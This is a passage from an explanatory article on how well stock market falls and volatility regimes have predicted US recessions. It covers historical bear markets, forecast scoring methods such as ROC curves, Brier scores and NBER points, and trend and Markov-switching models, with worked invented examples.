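Between December 1961 and June 1962 the S&P 500 fell 28%, a larger drop than in three of the eight bear markets that came with recessions, but the economy kept growing until December 1969. Checking stock prices against the leading indicators might not have helped, because those had also pointed to a recession in 1962, according to a 1967 newspaper column quoted in *Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions*, a web page on the history of Samuelson's line.

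The 1987 decline was deeper, at 33.5%, and most of it came in a few days. According to CIO, new computer trading programs sold automatically as prices fell, turning worries about the trade deficit and the Middle East into a collapse. The economic outlook was good, and the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash. The next recession came almost three years later. Many employers still prepared for a slump, and Morningstar's columnist recalls losing a job five weeks after the crash.

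Some analysts suggest using depth to distinguish bear markets that come with a recession from those that don't. Siegel found that falls without a recession were shorter and shallower, and TS Lombard makes the same argument. In the S&P 500 since 1946, the mean fall was 37% in the eight bear markets with a recession and 27% in the five without. But the two shallowest, in 1948–49 and 1957, both came with recessions, and the 1987 crash was deeper than three of the eight with one. More importantly, nobody knows the final depth when the index has first fallen 20%. A recession also deepens a fall by reducing profits, so the difference in depth may be a result of the recession and of little use in predicting it.

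### A recession without a bear market: 1990

The S&P 500 reached its 1990 high on 16 July, the month the NBER later chose as the economy's peak. By 11 October it had fallen to 295.46, 0.3 points above the 295.16 that would have marked a 20% fall, so the recession counts as a miss under the rule. Counting the decline as a bear market, as Standard & Poor's did, raises the precision since 1946 from 62% to 64% and the hit rate from 67% to 75%.

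The 10% threshold did no better as an early warning. The index fell 10.2% in January 1990, six months before the recession, but recovered to a record high by July, so an observer that month would have counted the January fall as another false alarm. The economic data were also unclear. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement April 25, 1991* (1991) noted that the main indicators peaked in four different months, from June to September, and changed little from month to month that summer.

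### Bear markets that came late: 2008 and 2020

A hit in the tables above means only that a recession began somewhere between the market's high and its low. But a forecaster doesn't get the signal until the index closes 20% below its high. Roy (2022), in *S&P 500 On Brink Of Bear Market*, gives that date for several bear markets, and the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* show when each recession became official.

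| First month of recession | S&P 500 closes 20% below its high | Lead time | Announcement of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1981 | 22 February 1982 | Almost 7 months late | 6 January 1982 |
| August 1990 | Never | None | 25 April 1991 |
| April 2001 | 12 March 2001 | Almost 3 weeks early | 26 November 2001 |
| January 2008 | 9 July 2008 | 6 months late | 1 December 2008 |
| March 2020 | 12 March 2020 | Almost 2 weeks late | 8 June 2020 |

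The S&P 500 has crossed the bear market line six times since 1980. Three crossings came during a recession, and two came without one, in October 1987 and on 13 June 2022 (Daniel 2022, *The S&P 500 officially enters bear market territory as the Dow plummets*). Only the 2001 crossing came before a recession, by less than three weeks. The 1982 bear market began seven weeks after the NBER had announced the recession, so forecasters learned nothing new from it. The bear market rule may therefore help to detect a recession that has already begun, but it has hardly ever forecast one in recent decades.

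This seems to conflict with CFRA's finding that bear markets lead recessions by an average of seven months. CFRA appears to measure the lead from the market's high, which nobody can identify until prices have fallen a long way. Tully's figures better show what a forecaster could see beforehand. In the six months before each of the 13 recessions from 1937 to 2007, the S&P 500 rose in six cases and fell by an average of 3.5% in another six. The only fall of more than 10% was 11.1%, before the 2001 recession.

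The 2007–09 recession is the best case for the rule as a detector. The S&P 500 reached its high on 9 October 2007, the economy peaked in December, and by July 2008 the index had fallen 20%. Published GDP was still rising in mid-2008, and according to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008), real sales did not peak until June. The 20% decline came almost five months before the committee confirmed the recession, and by 7 October the index was down 36%. But payroll employment had fallen every month since December 2007, which gave forecasters good reason to suspect a recession before the bear market began. Morningstar examined past recessions that had bear markets and found that in all of them except 2020, unemployment had risen for several months before share prices were down 20%.

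In 2020 the S&P 500 set its record on 19 February, during the last month of the expansion, and reached its low 33 days later. Share prices and the economy were reacting to the same news about the coronavirus at almost the same time. On 13 March, after the recession had begun, Tully argued that the stock market was right for once, and cited two economists who had recently raised their estimates of the odds of a recession to about 50%.

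## How a recession signal is scored

Counting hits and false alarms works for a signal that is either on or off, like the bear market rule. But a drawdown or a recession probability can take many values, so the count depends on the level at which the forecaster raises the alarm. Researchers therefore also use scores that cover many alarm levels at once, or that measure how accurate the stated probabilities are.

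The invented record below covers 14 quarters, four of them in recession. The forecaster uses a crude rule that sets the recession probability at twice the stock index's drawdown at the end of the quarter.

| Quarter | Drawdown | Stated probability | In recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | No |
| 2 | 3% | 6% | No |
| 3 | 12% | 24% | No |
| 4 | 5% | 10% | No |
| 5 | 1% | 2% | No |
| 6 | 8% | 16% | Yes |
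| 7 | 18% | 36% | Yes |
| 8 | 30% | 60% | Yes |
| 9 | 25% | 50% | Yes |
| 10 | 20% | 40% | No |
| 11 | 22% | 44% | No |
| 12 | 10% | 20% | No |
| 13 | 4% | 8% | No |
| 14 | 2% | 4% | No |

Someone who warned of recession in all 14 quarters would have a hit rate of 100%, so a hit rate is worthless on its own. It needs to be read alongside the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)

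For the person who always warns, this is also 100%. Their precision is 4/14, or 29%, which is the share of quarters in recession.

Accuracy, the share of all quarters called correctly, has the opposite flaw, because it rewards never warning. In the invented record, a 20% bear market rule warns in quarters 8 to 11. It detects half of the recession and is right in ten of the 14 quarters, but a rule that never warned would also be right in ten.

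### The ROC curve and the AUC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. According to *What Predicts U.S. Recessions?* (Liu and Moench, 2014), Peterson and Birdsall developed it in 1953 for detecting signals. The curve starts at a threshold so high that the alarm never sounds, and each lower threshold adds a point.

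| Alarm if drawdown is at least | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 15% | 3 | 2 | 75% | 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 3 | 4 | 75% | 40% | 43% |
| 8% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| 0% | 4 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 29% |

Each row is a point on a graph, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, with no alarms, and rises straight up to a hit rate of 50%. It then moves right, because the next two quarters to set off the alarm (11 and 10) came after the recession had ended but before share prices had recovered. It ends at the top right, where the alarm is always on. A signal unrelated to recessions would, on average, follow the diagonal between these corners, because lowering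 the threshold would add the same share of recession quarters as of other quarters. A perfect signal would go straight up to the top left corner and then across.

The AUC is the area under this curve. For the invented record it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.85. As Kelley explains in *Which leading indicators have done better at signaling past recessions?* (2019), the AUC is also the probability that the signal correctly ranks a randomly chosen recession quarter above a randomly chosen other quarter. The record has 4 × 10 = 40 such pairs. The drawdowns of 30% and 25% are larger than those of all ten non-recession quarters, the 18% drawdown is larger than eight of them, and the 8% drawdown is larger than six. The signal therefore ranks 34 of the 40 pairs correctly, which gives 0.85.

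The AUC depends only on how the signal ranks the quarters, so the drawdowns and the stated probabilities have the same AUC. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold. It also doesn't change automatically when recessions are rarer, which makes it easy to compare signals across periods but can mislead a forecaster who wants to know how far to trust an alarm.

### A good AUC with mostly false alarms

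Suppose a recession starts in 4% of quarters, which is about the US average since 1945. A rule catches 70% of the starts and also fires in 20% of the other quarters. Over 1,000 quarters, the results would be:

| | Recession starts | No recession starts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 28 | 192 | 220 |
| No alarm | 12 | 768 | 780 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Only 28 of the 220 alarms are right, a precision of about 13%. Yet the rule's AUC is 0.75, halfway between chance and perfection. (For a signal that is only on or off, the AUC is the average of the hit rate and the share of other quarters without an alarm, here 70% and 80%.) The false-alarm rate looks modest, but it applies to 960 quarters, while the hit rate applies to only 40. In general:

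precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

For half the alarms to be right at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 20% to about 3%. The rule is still useful. After an alarm, the chance that a recession is starting rises from 4% to 13%, though a recession remains unlikely. Without an alarm, the chance falls to 1.5%.

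Stekler and Ye (2016), in *Evaluating a Leading Indicator*, found the same pattern in real data for the term spread. Their model of whether the economy would be in recession 12 months later had an AUC of 0.81 for 1960–2013. With a warning threshold of 25%, it correctly flagged 58 of the 101 recession months but also flagged 88 other months, so 40% of its warnings were right. Stekler and Ye attribute the high AUC to the many months in which the model correctly gave no warning, 455 at that threshold. For rare events, they prefer a precision-recall curve, which leaves out these months and compares the hit rate with the share of warnings that were false.

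### Scoring the stated probabilities

A forecaster who says 60% should do better than one who says 20% if a recession follows, and worse if it doesn't. The Brier score, also called the quadratic probability score, measures this by averaging the squared gaps between the probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise

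In quarter 8 of the invented record, the forecaster said 60% and the economy was in recession, so the squared gap is (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. In quarter 10 the forecaster said 40% and there was no recession, which also gives 0.16. The average over all 14 quarters is 0.143, and a perfect score is 0.

A Brier score means little without a comparison. If recessions fill 15% of quarters, always forecasting 15% gives a score of 0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15² = 0.1275, so a model scoring 0.12 would be only slightly better than a constant forecast. If the event is the start of a recession, at 4% of quarters, the constant forecast scores 0.038, and a model scoring 0.05 would be worse. In the invented record, with recessions in 29% of quarters, the constant forecast scores 0.204, and the forecaster's 0.143 is 30% lower.

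The Brier score can also detect miscalibrated probabilities, which the AUC cannot. If the forecaster halves every probability, the ranking of the quarters stays the same and the AUC remains 0.85, but the Brier score rises to 0.192 and most of the advantage over the constant forecast disappears. Camacho, Romeu and Ramallo (2026), in *Probabilistic Classification in Business Cycles Identification Based on Generalized ROC*, warn that the AUC can mislead because it ignores the scale of the probabilities. They propose adding the threshold to the ROC curve as a third dimension.

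Another score uses the likelihood, the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. It starts with the probability stated for the actual outcome in each quarter: 0.60 in quarter 8, for example, and 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 in quarter 10. Multiplying these together gives the likelihood, and researchers usually add up the logarithms instead. The simplest pseudo R-squared then compares the model with a constant forecast:

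pseudo R-squared = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model ÷ log-likelihood of the constant forecast)

For the invented record, the score is 1 − (−5.96 ÷ −8.38) = 0.29. A score of 0 means the model is no better than the constant, and the score can be negative on new data. *Predicting U.S. Recessions*, by Estrella and Mishkin, uses a version of this score to compare share prices with other indicators.

The likelihood penalizes overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. The forecaster gave a 0% probability of recession in quarter 1. If that quarter had been in a recession, the Brier score would have risen by only 0.07, but the likelihood would have been zero, however accurate the later forecasts were.

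### The NBER's points system

Before these methods became common, economists at the NBER judged indicators with a points system. *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators* (Moore and Shiskin, 1967) gave each series up to 100 points on each of six criteria and took a weighted average. The NBER's 1966 list of indicators gave share prices the following scores.

| Criterion | What earns points | Weight | Share prices |
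|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | A key role in business cycles and broad coverage | 20% | 75 |
| Statistical adequacy | Sound, long and consistent data | 20% | 74 |
| Conformity | Rising in expansions and falling in recessions | 20% | 77 |
| Timing | Leading, or lagging, consistently | 20% | 87 |
| Currency | Prompt publication | 10% | 100 |
| Smoothness | Few erratic movements | 10% | 80 |
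| Overall | | | 81 |

The average indicator scored 62, and only four of the 120 series, including share prices, reached 80. According to Moore and Shiskin's *The 1966 List of Indicators* (1967), share prices had led 33 of the 44 peaks and troughs in the economy since 1873, with a median lead of four months.

Share prices could score so well despite their false alarms because false alarms barely lowered the score. Most of the conformity points depended on whether a series rose between each trough and the next peak and fell between each peak and the next trough. Extra falls in between did not affect this comparison. A separate item counted extra turns, but it was worth at most 20 of the 100 conformity points. Conformity made up a fifth of the total, so false alarms could lower an indicator's total score by no more than four points. Half of the turns were also troughs, where a lead means that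 share prices recovered before the economy did, which doesn't help predict a recession.

The four-month lead is measured from the market's own high or low, as are the leads that investment firms quote today. Moore and Shiskin knew that the usable lead can be shorter. In one example, a series on factory hiring led another employment indicator by four months, but smoothing out its erratic movements and allowing for publication delays cut the usable lead to two. They gave no points for a longer average lead, because three months may leave too little time to act and 30 months may be too early to be useful.

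Moore and Shiskin described their scores as rough and compared them to exam grades, which depend on the questions and the examiner. But the scoring system could at least separate an indicator from noise. When they scored an artificial series built from random numbers, the series scored zero for conformity on all four starting dates they tried, and zero for timing on three of them.

### What Berge and Jordà changed

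Berge and Jordà (2011), in *Evaluating the Classification of Economic Activity into Recessions and Expansions*, replaced such judgements with ROC methods. They asked how well the NBER committee classifies economic activity, which indexes best capture the current state of the economy, and which indicators best predict its turning points and how far ahead. In an earlier version, *The Classification of Economic Activity into Expansions and Recessions* (2009), they called the methods "novel to economics".

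The points system depended on weights that Moore and Shiskin chose. A pseudo R-squared measures how well a particular model's probabilities fit the data. Liu and Moench argue that neither directly measures what matters here, the ability to tell recessions from expansions. The AUC measures this directly, and for a single indicator it needs no model. Researchers can calculate it for each horizon, such as three, six or 12 months ahead, and test whether the gap between two indicators is larger than chance would produce.

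Berge and Jordà also used the methods to check the NBER's recession dates, which nearly every other test treats as correct. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Diagnosing Recessions* (2010), they found the NBER committee's dating was better than all the alternatives they examined.

Moore and Shiskin gave credit for prompt publication, but the AUC does not. Kelley, who also uses the AUC, concedes that the calculation treats data as known when the events happen, although many series are published late and later revised. Such comparisons probably understate the practical value of share prices, which are available immediately and not revised.

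### What counts as a predicted recession

Suppose the signal in the invented record must now predict whether a recession will start within the next year, instead of identifying quarters in which the economy was in recession. It should then warn in quarters 2 to 5. Quarters 6 to 9 are not scored because the recession has already begun. Assuming no recession starts in the year after quarter 14, the signal should not warn in the other six quarters.

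The drawdowns in quarters 2 to 5 were 3%, 12%, 5% and 1%, while those in the silent quarters were 0%, 20%, 22%, 10%, 4% and 2%. The signal now ranks only ten of the 24 pairs correctly, so its AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.42, worse than chance. An AUC therefore means little without its horizon.

The score also depends on the length of the window. A 10% threshold gives an alarm in quarter 3, six months before the recession, which is a hit with a one-year window but a false alarm with a three-month window. Longer windows also make every signal look more precise. For a random month since 1945, the chance of a US recession starting is about 16% within one year and about 32% within two, so doubling the window from one year to two would double the precision of an alarm that went off at random.

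Researchers must also decide whether to count months or recessions. Stekler and Ye compare the forecaster with a motorist who wants to know whether it will snow at any time during an eight-hour trip, not whether the forecast is right for each hour. When they set the threshold for a signal at a 30% probability of recession, the term spread flagged only 51% of recession months, but it predicted all eight recessions, with seven false signals.

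### The cost of each mistake

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the invented record, a 25% threshold gives two misses and no false alarms, and an 8% threshold gives no misses and four false alarms. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the 25% threshold is better. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the 8% threshold is better, because four false alarms count as 4 and two misses count as 10. The thresholds are equally good when a miss is exactly twice as bad.

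Many researchers avoid deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm by choosing the threshold with the largest gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, a gap known as the Youden index. Jordà (2013), in *Assessing the Historical Role of Credit*, shows that this threshold is the best choice only under particular assumptions, for example that recessions and expansions are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad. When recessions start in 4% of quarters, choosing this threshold means treating a miss as 24 times as bad as a false alarm, because there are 24 quarters without a start for each one with a start.

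In a real example from Kelley, a negative term spread identified 57% of recession months a year ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Raising the threshold from zero to 0.94 percentage points, where the gap between the two rates was largest, increased the hit rate to 88% but the false-alarm rate to 19%. With recessions in 12% of months, precision would drop from about 61% to about 39%. A finance ministry planning for emergencies might prefer the higher threshold, while a company deciding whether to lay off staff might prefer zero.

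The better signal can also change when missed recessions and false alarms aren't equally harmful. Jordà points out that two ROC curves can cross, so the signal with the larger AUC can be worse in the range where the user would set the alarm.

### Many months but few recessions

Monthly data make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the event is a recession starting within 12 months, each recession produces 12 consecutive months marked "yes", and the signal usually changes little over that time. These months are not independent tests because their 12-month windows overlap. Stekler and Ye's sample had 101 recession months but only eight recessions.

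Treating months as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in an AUC. A standard formula, which Liu and Moench use, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.76 to 0.87 for Stekler and Ye's AUC of 0.81 if all 644 months are independent. A rougher but more realistic calculation counts each recession as one observation and divides the rest of the period into about 43 stretches of the same average length, which widens the interval to about 0.62 to 1. That is enough to show that the signal is better than chance, but not that it is better than another signal with an AUC of 0.75.

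Tests on new data have even fewer cases. Liu and Moench estimated their models on data up to August 1985 and tested them on the period up to 2011, which had only three recessions. With so few cases, catching or missing one recession can change how signals rank. Average lead times are also unreliable when they come from few cases. Moore and Shiskin found that the unemployment rate for married men led economic peaks by an average of 15 months, but that average came from only two peaks, and longer records for related series suggested a lead of about four months.

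### Naive benchmarks

A recession signal is useful only if it scores better than a simple forecast. Tully retells a story about the economist Milton Friedman from James Lorie, a finance professor at the University of Chicago. A doctoral student was presenting a model that relied heavily on recent share prices to forecast US growth. Friedman asked how its predictions for the next year were better than the average growth of the last five years.

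Suppose growth over the past five years was 2.9%, 2.1%, 3.4%, 2.6% and 2.0%. The benchmark forecast for next year is the average, 2.6%. If growth turns out to be 2.4%, the benchmark is off by 0.2 percentage points, and a share price model that predicted 1.9% is off by 0.5. To be worth using, the model has to have a smaller average error than the benchmark over many years. But the benchmark would almost never predict a fall in output, so a model could be less accurate in most years and still be valuable if it was much more accurate in the few years with a recession.

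For recession probabilities, the equivalent benchmark is the constant forecast, which is built into the pseudo R-squared and is easy to calculate for the Brier score. Another simple benchmark is a forecast that the economy will be in the same state this month as last month. Using the NBER's dates from October 1945 to April 2020, this forecast would have been wrong in 24 of 894 months, with a hit rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of less than 2% and an AUC of 0.94. But it would have missed the first month of all 12 recessions, and it would have been unusable in real time because the NBER's committee announces its dates with a delay. A similar AUC for detecting recessions therefore does not show that a share price model can predict one.

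## Trend rules and bull and bear regimes

The bear market rule depends only on how far the index is below its highest level. Forecasters who find this too crude often look at trends or regimes instead. A trend rule compares the index with its recent past, such as its average over the last ten months or its level a year ago. A regime is a persistent state of the market, such as rising and calm or falling and volatile. Forecasters can't observe a regime directly, so they use a statistical model to infer it from returns.

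Drawdowns, trend rules and regime models can classify the same market differently. An index that fell 40% two years ago and has climbed steadily since may still have a large drawdown, but its trend is up. An index that rises and falls by 8% in alternate months has no deep drawdown and hardly any trend, but a regime model would probably classify it as volatile.

### Moving average rules

A common trend rule signals when the latest month-end close is below the average of the last ten month-end closes. A simpler rule signals when the index is lower than a year earlier. The table shows both rules for the invented index from the first section, in which the recession began in August. The index closed at 105 in January and 108 in February.

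| Month | Close | Close a year earlier | Change over the year | 10-month average | Close below average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 110 | 88 | +25% | 100.4 | No |
| April | 106 | 89 | +19% | 101.8 | No |
| May | 98 | 91 | +8% | 102.2 | Yes |
| June | 102 | 92 | +11% | 102.9 | Yes |
| July | 97 | 94 | +3% | 102.9 | Yes |
| August | 91 | 95 | −4% | 102.1 | Yes |
| September | 87 | 97 | −10% | 100.7 | Yes |
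| October | 84 | 99 | −15% | 98.8 | Yes |
| November | 93 | 101 | −8% | 97.6 | Yes |
| December | 101 | 103 | −2% | 96.9 | No |

The moving average rule signals at the end of May, two months before the recession starts and four months before the index is 20% below its high. The one-year rule signals at the end of August, a month into the recession.

The early signal is fragile. If the index had closed at 104 in June instead of 102, it would have been above its average of 103.1, and the signal would have switched off for a month before coming back on in July. The 200-day moving average covers nearly the same period, because a month has about 21 trading days. But people who follow it compare the index with the average every day, so the signal can switch on and off more often.

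Haase and Neuenkirch (2020), in *Forecasting Stock Market Recessions in the US*, use a third version that calls the market bearish when the S&P 500's average monthly return over 16 months is negative. Because they use logarithmic returns, the average is negative exactly when the index, including dividends, has fallen over those 16 months. They argue that a shorter window might produce too many turning points, while a longer one would give too little weight to recent prices.

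Investors mostly use moving averages to decide when to buy and sell, and Haase and Neuenkirch use theirs as a benchmark for a trading strategy. Trading profit doesn't measure how well a signal predicts recessions. An investor who sold on a moving-average signal early in the 2022 bear market avoided a loss, but a recession forecaster has to count that signal as a false alarm.

The record of bear markets limits how well a 200-day rule can have done against recession dates. When an index first closes 20% below its high, it is at its lowest level since that high, so it must be below its 200-day average unless the high was recent and followed a very steep rise. The rule would therefore almost certainly have been on during all five bear markets since 1946 that came without a recession. Even if it caught all 12 recessions, its precision could be at most 12/17, or 71%. The true figure is probably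 much lower, because the S&P 500 had 43 falls of at least 10% by October 2022, and many of them would have taken it below its average.

### Dating bull and bear markets afterwards

Researchers who want a consistent list of past bull and bear markets often use an algorithm to find the turning points. Haase and Neuenkirch describe two. The one by Pagan and Sossounov adapts a method for dating business cycles, and works mainly with minimum durations:

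1. Mark a month as a peak if its price is higher than every price in the eight months before and after it, and as a trough if its price is lower than all of them.
2. Where two peaks or two troughs follow each other, keep the higher peak or the lower trough.
3. Drop any turning points in the first and last six months of the data.
4. Drop full cycles shorter than 16 months, and single bull or bear markets shorter than four months unless the price moved by more than 20%.

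Lunde and Timmermann's algorithm uses only the size of price changes. Haase and Neuenkirch's version identifies a bear market once the index has fallen 15% from its latest peak, and a bull market once it has risen 20% from its latest trough. It dates the start of each back to that peak or trough.

In the invented index, both algorithms date the start of the bear market to the March high of 110. With the Lunde and Timmermann algorithm, an observer could have known this at the end of August, when the index closed at 91, or 17% below the high. The Pagan and Sossounov algorithm requires eight months of data after a peak, so an observer using it could not have confirmed the March peak until the end of November. By then the recession was in its fourth month and share prices had passed their low.

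Both algorithms suit historical research, but lead times measured from their dates have the same flaw as leads measured from the market's high.

### The Markov-switching model

James Hamilton brought Markov-switching models into business cycle research in 1989. These models treat the regime as hidden and estimate the probability of each possible regime. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2014) lists recessions, financial panics and currency crises among the events that come with dramatic breaks in economic data.

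In the two-state version that Haase and Neuenkirch apply to the S&P 500, the return in each month depends on the state of the market:

return = mean of the state + standard deviation of the state × random shock

The shock is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model also has transition probabilities, the chances of staying in a state or leaving it. These depend only on the current state, which is what "Markov" refers to. Researchers choose the parameter values that make the observed returns most likely. The values below are invented but plausible for monthly returns.

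| | Calm state | Turbulent state |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | +1% | −1% |
| Standard deviation | 3% | 6% |
| Chance of staying in the state next month | 97% | 90% |

A turbulent spell lasts ten months on average (1 ÷ 0.10) and a calm one about 33 months (1 ÷ 0.03). In the long run, the market is in the turbulent state 23% of the time, or (1 − 0.97) ÷ (2 − 0.97 − 0.90), using the formula in Barigozzi and Massacci (2024), *Modelling Large Dimensional Datasets with Markov Switching Factor Models*.

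Each new return changes the probability that the market is in the turbulent state. Suppose that probability was 10% at the end of April and the index falls 6% in May. The update has three steps:

1. **Carry the old probability forward.** The market may have stayed turbulent or just become so: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.117.
2. **Compare how well each state explains the return.** In the calm state, a 6% fall is 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, and the normal distribution gives it a density of 0.00874. In the turbulent state it is only 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, with a density of 0.0470. The fall is about 5.4 times as likely in the turbulent state.
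3. **Combine the two.** The turbulent state gets 0.117 × 0.0470 = 0.00550 and the calm state 0.883 × 0.00874 = 0.00772. The new probability of turbulence is 0.00550 ÷ (0.00550 + 0.00772), or 42%.

If the index falls another 4% in June, the same steps raise the probability to 53%. Many researchers say the regime has changed when the probability passes 50%, which happens at the end of June. Haase and Neuenkirch also try a threshold of 25%, for users who worry more about missing a bear market. That threshold would have raised the alarm a month earlier.

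A large rise can also increase the probability of turbulence. If the index had gained 10% in May instead of losing 6%, that probability would have jumped to 53%, because a move of that size is so rare in the calm state. With values like these, the model responds mainly to volatility, so a violent rebound counts as evidence of a bear regime. Under a drawdown or trend rule, the same month would be a favorable sign.

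### What the model knew at the time

The probabilities in this example are filtered probabilities, meaning each month's estimate uses only returns up to that month. Smoothed probabilities also use later returns to revise earlier estimates.

The revision can be large. At the end of May the forecaster put the probability of the turbulent regime at 42%. After the 4% fall in June, the smoothed probability for May becomes 54%, so a chart drawn in July would show the regime starting in May, even though no one saw a probability above 50% until the end of June. If the index had risen 4% in June, the smoothed probability for May would have dropped to 31%, and the chart would show no change of regime. Smoothing therefore tends to move signals earlier and erase some false alarms, which makes the model look better than it was in real time.

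Filtered probabilities can contain hindsight too. If a researcher estimates the means, volatilities and transition probabilities on data from 1950 to 2020, the crashes of 1987 and 2008 help define what counts as turbulent in the filtered probability for 1973. A fair test re-estimates the model each month using only earlier data. Haase and Neuenkirch do this in one part of their study, but most of the evidence on recessions comes from models estimated on the whole sample.

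### False alarms from regime models

Most researchers accept that stock regimes and business cycles are related. Schwert's *Business Cycles, Financial Crises, and Stock Volatility* (1989) found that between 1834 and 1987, US share prices were more volatile during recessions and financial crises. Hamilton and Lin (1996), in *Stock Market Volatility and the Business Cycle*, modelled monthly stock returns and industrial production together, with related hidden states for each. They found that high volatility came in episodes of about a year, separated by longer quiet periods. Barigozzi and Massacci found that the regimes in a large set of US stock returns closely follow the business cycle.

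Chauvet (1999), in *Stock market fluctuations and the business cycle*, asked whether stock regimes come early enough to be useful. The study uses US data from 1954 to 1994 and extracts one factor, a summary of movements shared by several series, from financial data and another from economic data. The stock market factor led the business cycle factor, and Chauvet concluded that it could help anticipate turning points in real time.

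*Nonlinear Risk* (Chauvet and Potter, 1998) applied a model to monthly returns from 1954 to 1997 on two broad share indexes and on the shares of IBM and General Motors. The model identified ten bear markets over a period with seven recessions, and every recession except that of 1960–61 came with a bear market. If each of the other six recessions came with only one bear market, four of the ten bear markets were false alarms, which gives a hit rate of 86% and a precision of 60%.

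*Factor Analysis of Permanent and Transitory Dynamics of the U.S. Economy* (Senyuz, 2010) splits US share prices from 1952 to 2008 into a long-run trend, shared with dividends and earnings, and temporary swings around it. Senyuz writes that bear regimes in the temporary swings signalled "15 of the last 10 recessions". They caught all 10 recessions but also gave five false alarms, for a hit rate of 100% and a precision of 67%. The false alarms included the 1987 crash and a slowdown in the 1970s.

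These precisions are close to the plain 20% rule's precision of 62%. With so few recessions, the small differences could easily be due to chance, and the regime models also had the advantage of hindsight. They caught more recessions than the 20% rule, which missed four of the 12 since 1946, but lowering the drawdown threshold can also do that, with more false alarms.

In Senyuz's model, all the trend's bear regimes overlapped with recessions, but one that began in 1966 lasted ten years and covered two of them. That is too long to help anyone time a recession, even though the regime would be correct in a simple count.

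The choice of index may matter more than the choice of model. When Chauvet and Potter fitted a separate model to each of their series, the bear regimes of an index that gives every company equal weight responded strongly to most recessions, while the regimes of IBM and General Motors matched recessions less well. This suggests that a fall across many smaller companies is a better sign of recession than a fall in a few giants, which is a reason for caution when a handful of large companies move the S&P 500.

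### How early the signals came

Chauvet and Potter found that bear markets usually start a couple of months before a recession and end in the middle of it. But they dated the bear markets from smoothed probabilities, so a forecaster would have recognised them later than those dates, perhaps only after the recession had begun.

In Senyuz's study the median lead was one quarter, but the rule for dating a bear regime requires a probability of at least 50% for two consecutive quarters. The forecaster therefore has to wait one more quarter before counting the signal, which eliminates the typical lead even before any allowance for smoothing.

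In *What Does Financial Volatility Tell Us About Macroeconomic Fluctuations?*, Chauvet, Senyuz and Yoldas (2012) combined the volatility of the stock market, separate industries and government bonds into one monthly factor for 1971 to 2009. They then used a two-state model to divide the period into high and low volatility. The table shows how long before each economic peak the high-volatility state began, according to smoothed probabilities.

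| Economic peak | Lead of the high-volatility state |
|---|---|
| November 1973 | 2 months |
| January 1980 | 4 months |
| July 1981 | 10 months |
| July 1990 | None |
| March 2001 | 35 months |
| December 2007 | 5 months |

The median lead is four and a half months, which would be useful if it held in real time. The mean is over nine months, mostly because of the 2001 recession. The high-volatility state began in early 1998, around the Asian and Russian financial crises, and lasted until after that recession had ended. Chauvet and colleagues treat this as an early warning of the 2001 recession and name only the 1987 crash as an exception. But a forecaster who predicted a recession within a year would have been wrong in both 1998 and 1999.

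They also ran the model on data as it would have arrived between 2004 and 2009. The probability of high volatility rose steeply around the middle of 2007, when trouble in the housing market began to make headlines, several months before the economy peaked in December. This is the best evidence that a regime model can give advance notice, since the 20% rule did not signal until July 2008. But it comes from a single recession, which began in the financial system, and the signal was based on bonds as well as shares.

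### A recent test in six countries

Ricordi, Sola and colleagues (2026), in *When volatility turns, recessions follow*, tested the order in which stock market volatility and economic growth change. Their model has a high- and a low-growth state for the economy and a high- and a low-volatility state for the stock market. They compared three restricted versions, in which the two sets of states are independent, volatility changes first, or growth changes first. On quarterly data ending in 2019, the version with volatility first fitted best in the United States, Britain, Japan and France, with the volatile state typically starting one or two quarters before the recession. In Germany and Italy, the two sets of states were independent. Ricordi and colleagues suggest that this is because companies there depend more on banks than on share markets.

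The result is weaker than the title suggests, especially for the United States, where the estimates use data only up to 1985. For 1986 to 2019, Ricordi and colleagues found that volatility and growth were independent, so for that period the model gives US forecasters no reason to expect a recession after volatility rises.

The lead is also partly an assumption, because the version with volatility first makes the economy's state in each quarter follow the market's state in the quarter before. By construction, it has a lead of exactly one quarter and no false alarms, and the test shows only that this pattern fits better than the alternatives. A list of historical episodes supports the timing, but it contains only cases where a recession followed, so it gives no estimate of precision.

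The list also uses the model's own recession dates. By those dates, the volatile state came two quarters before the 1973–74 recession and one quarter before the 1981 recession. By the NBER's dates, those recessions began in December 1973 and August 1981, in the same quarters as the volatile states. The volatile state still came one quarter before the 1980 and 2008 recessions by the NBER's dates. Even then, a forecaster with quarterly data cannot complete the calculation until the quarter ends, which is about when the recession starts.

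A restricted version of a model can never fit the data better than the general version that contains it. Yet for the United States and Germany, some restricted versions have a better reported fit, which suggests that the estimation did not find the best parameter values for the general model. The comparisons for those two countries are therefore less reliable.

### Predicting the market from the economy

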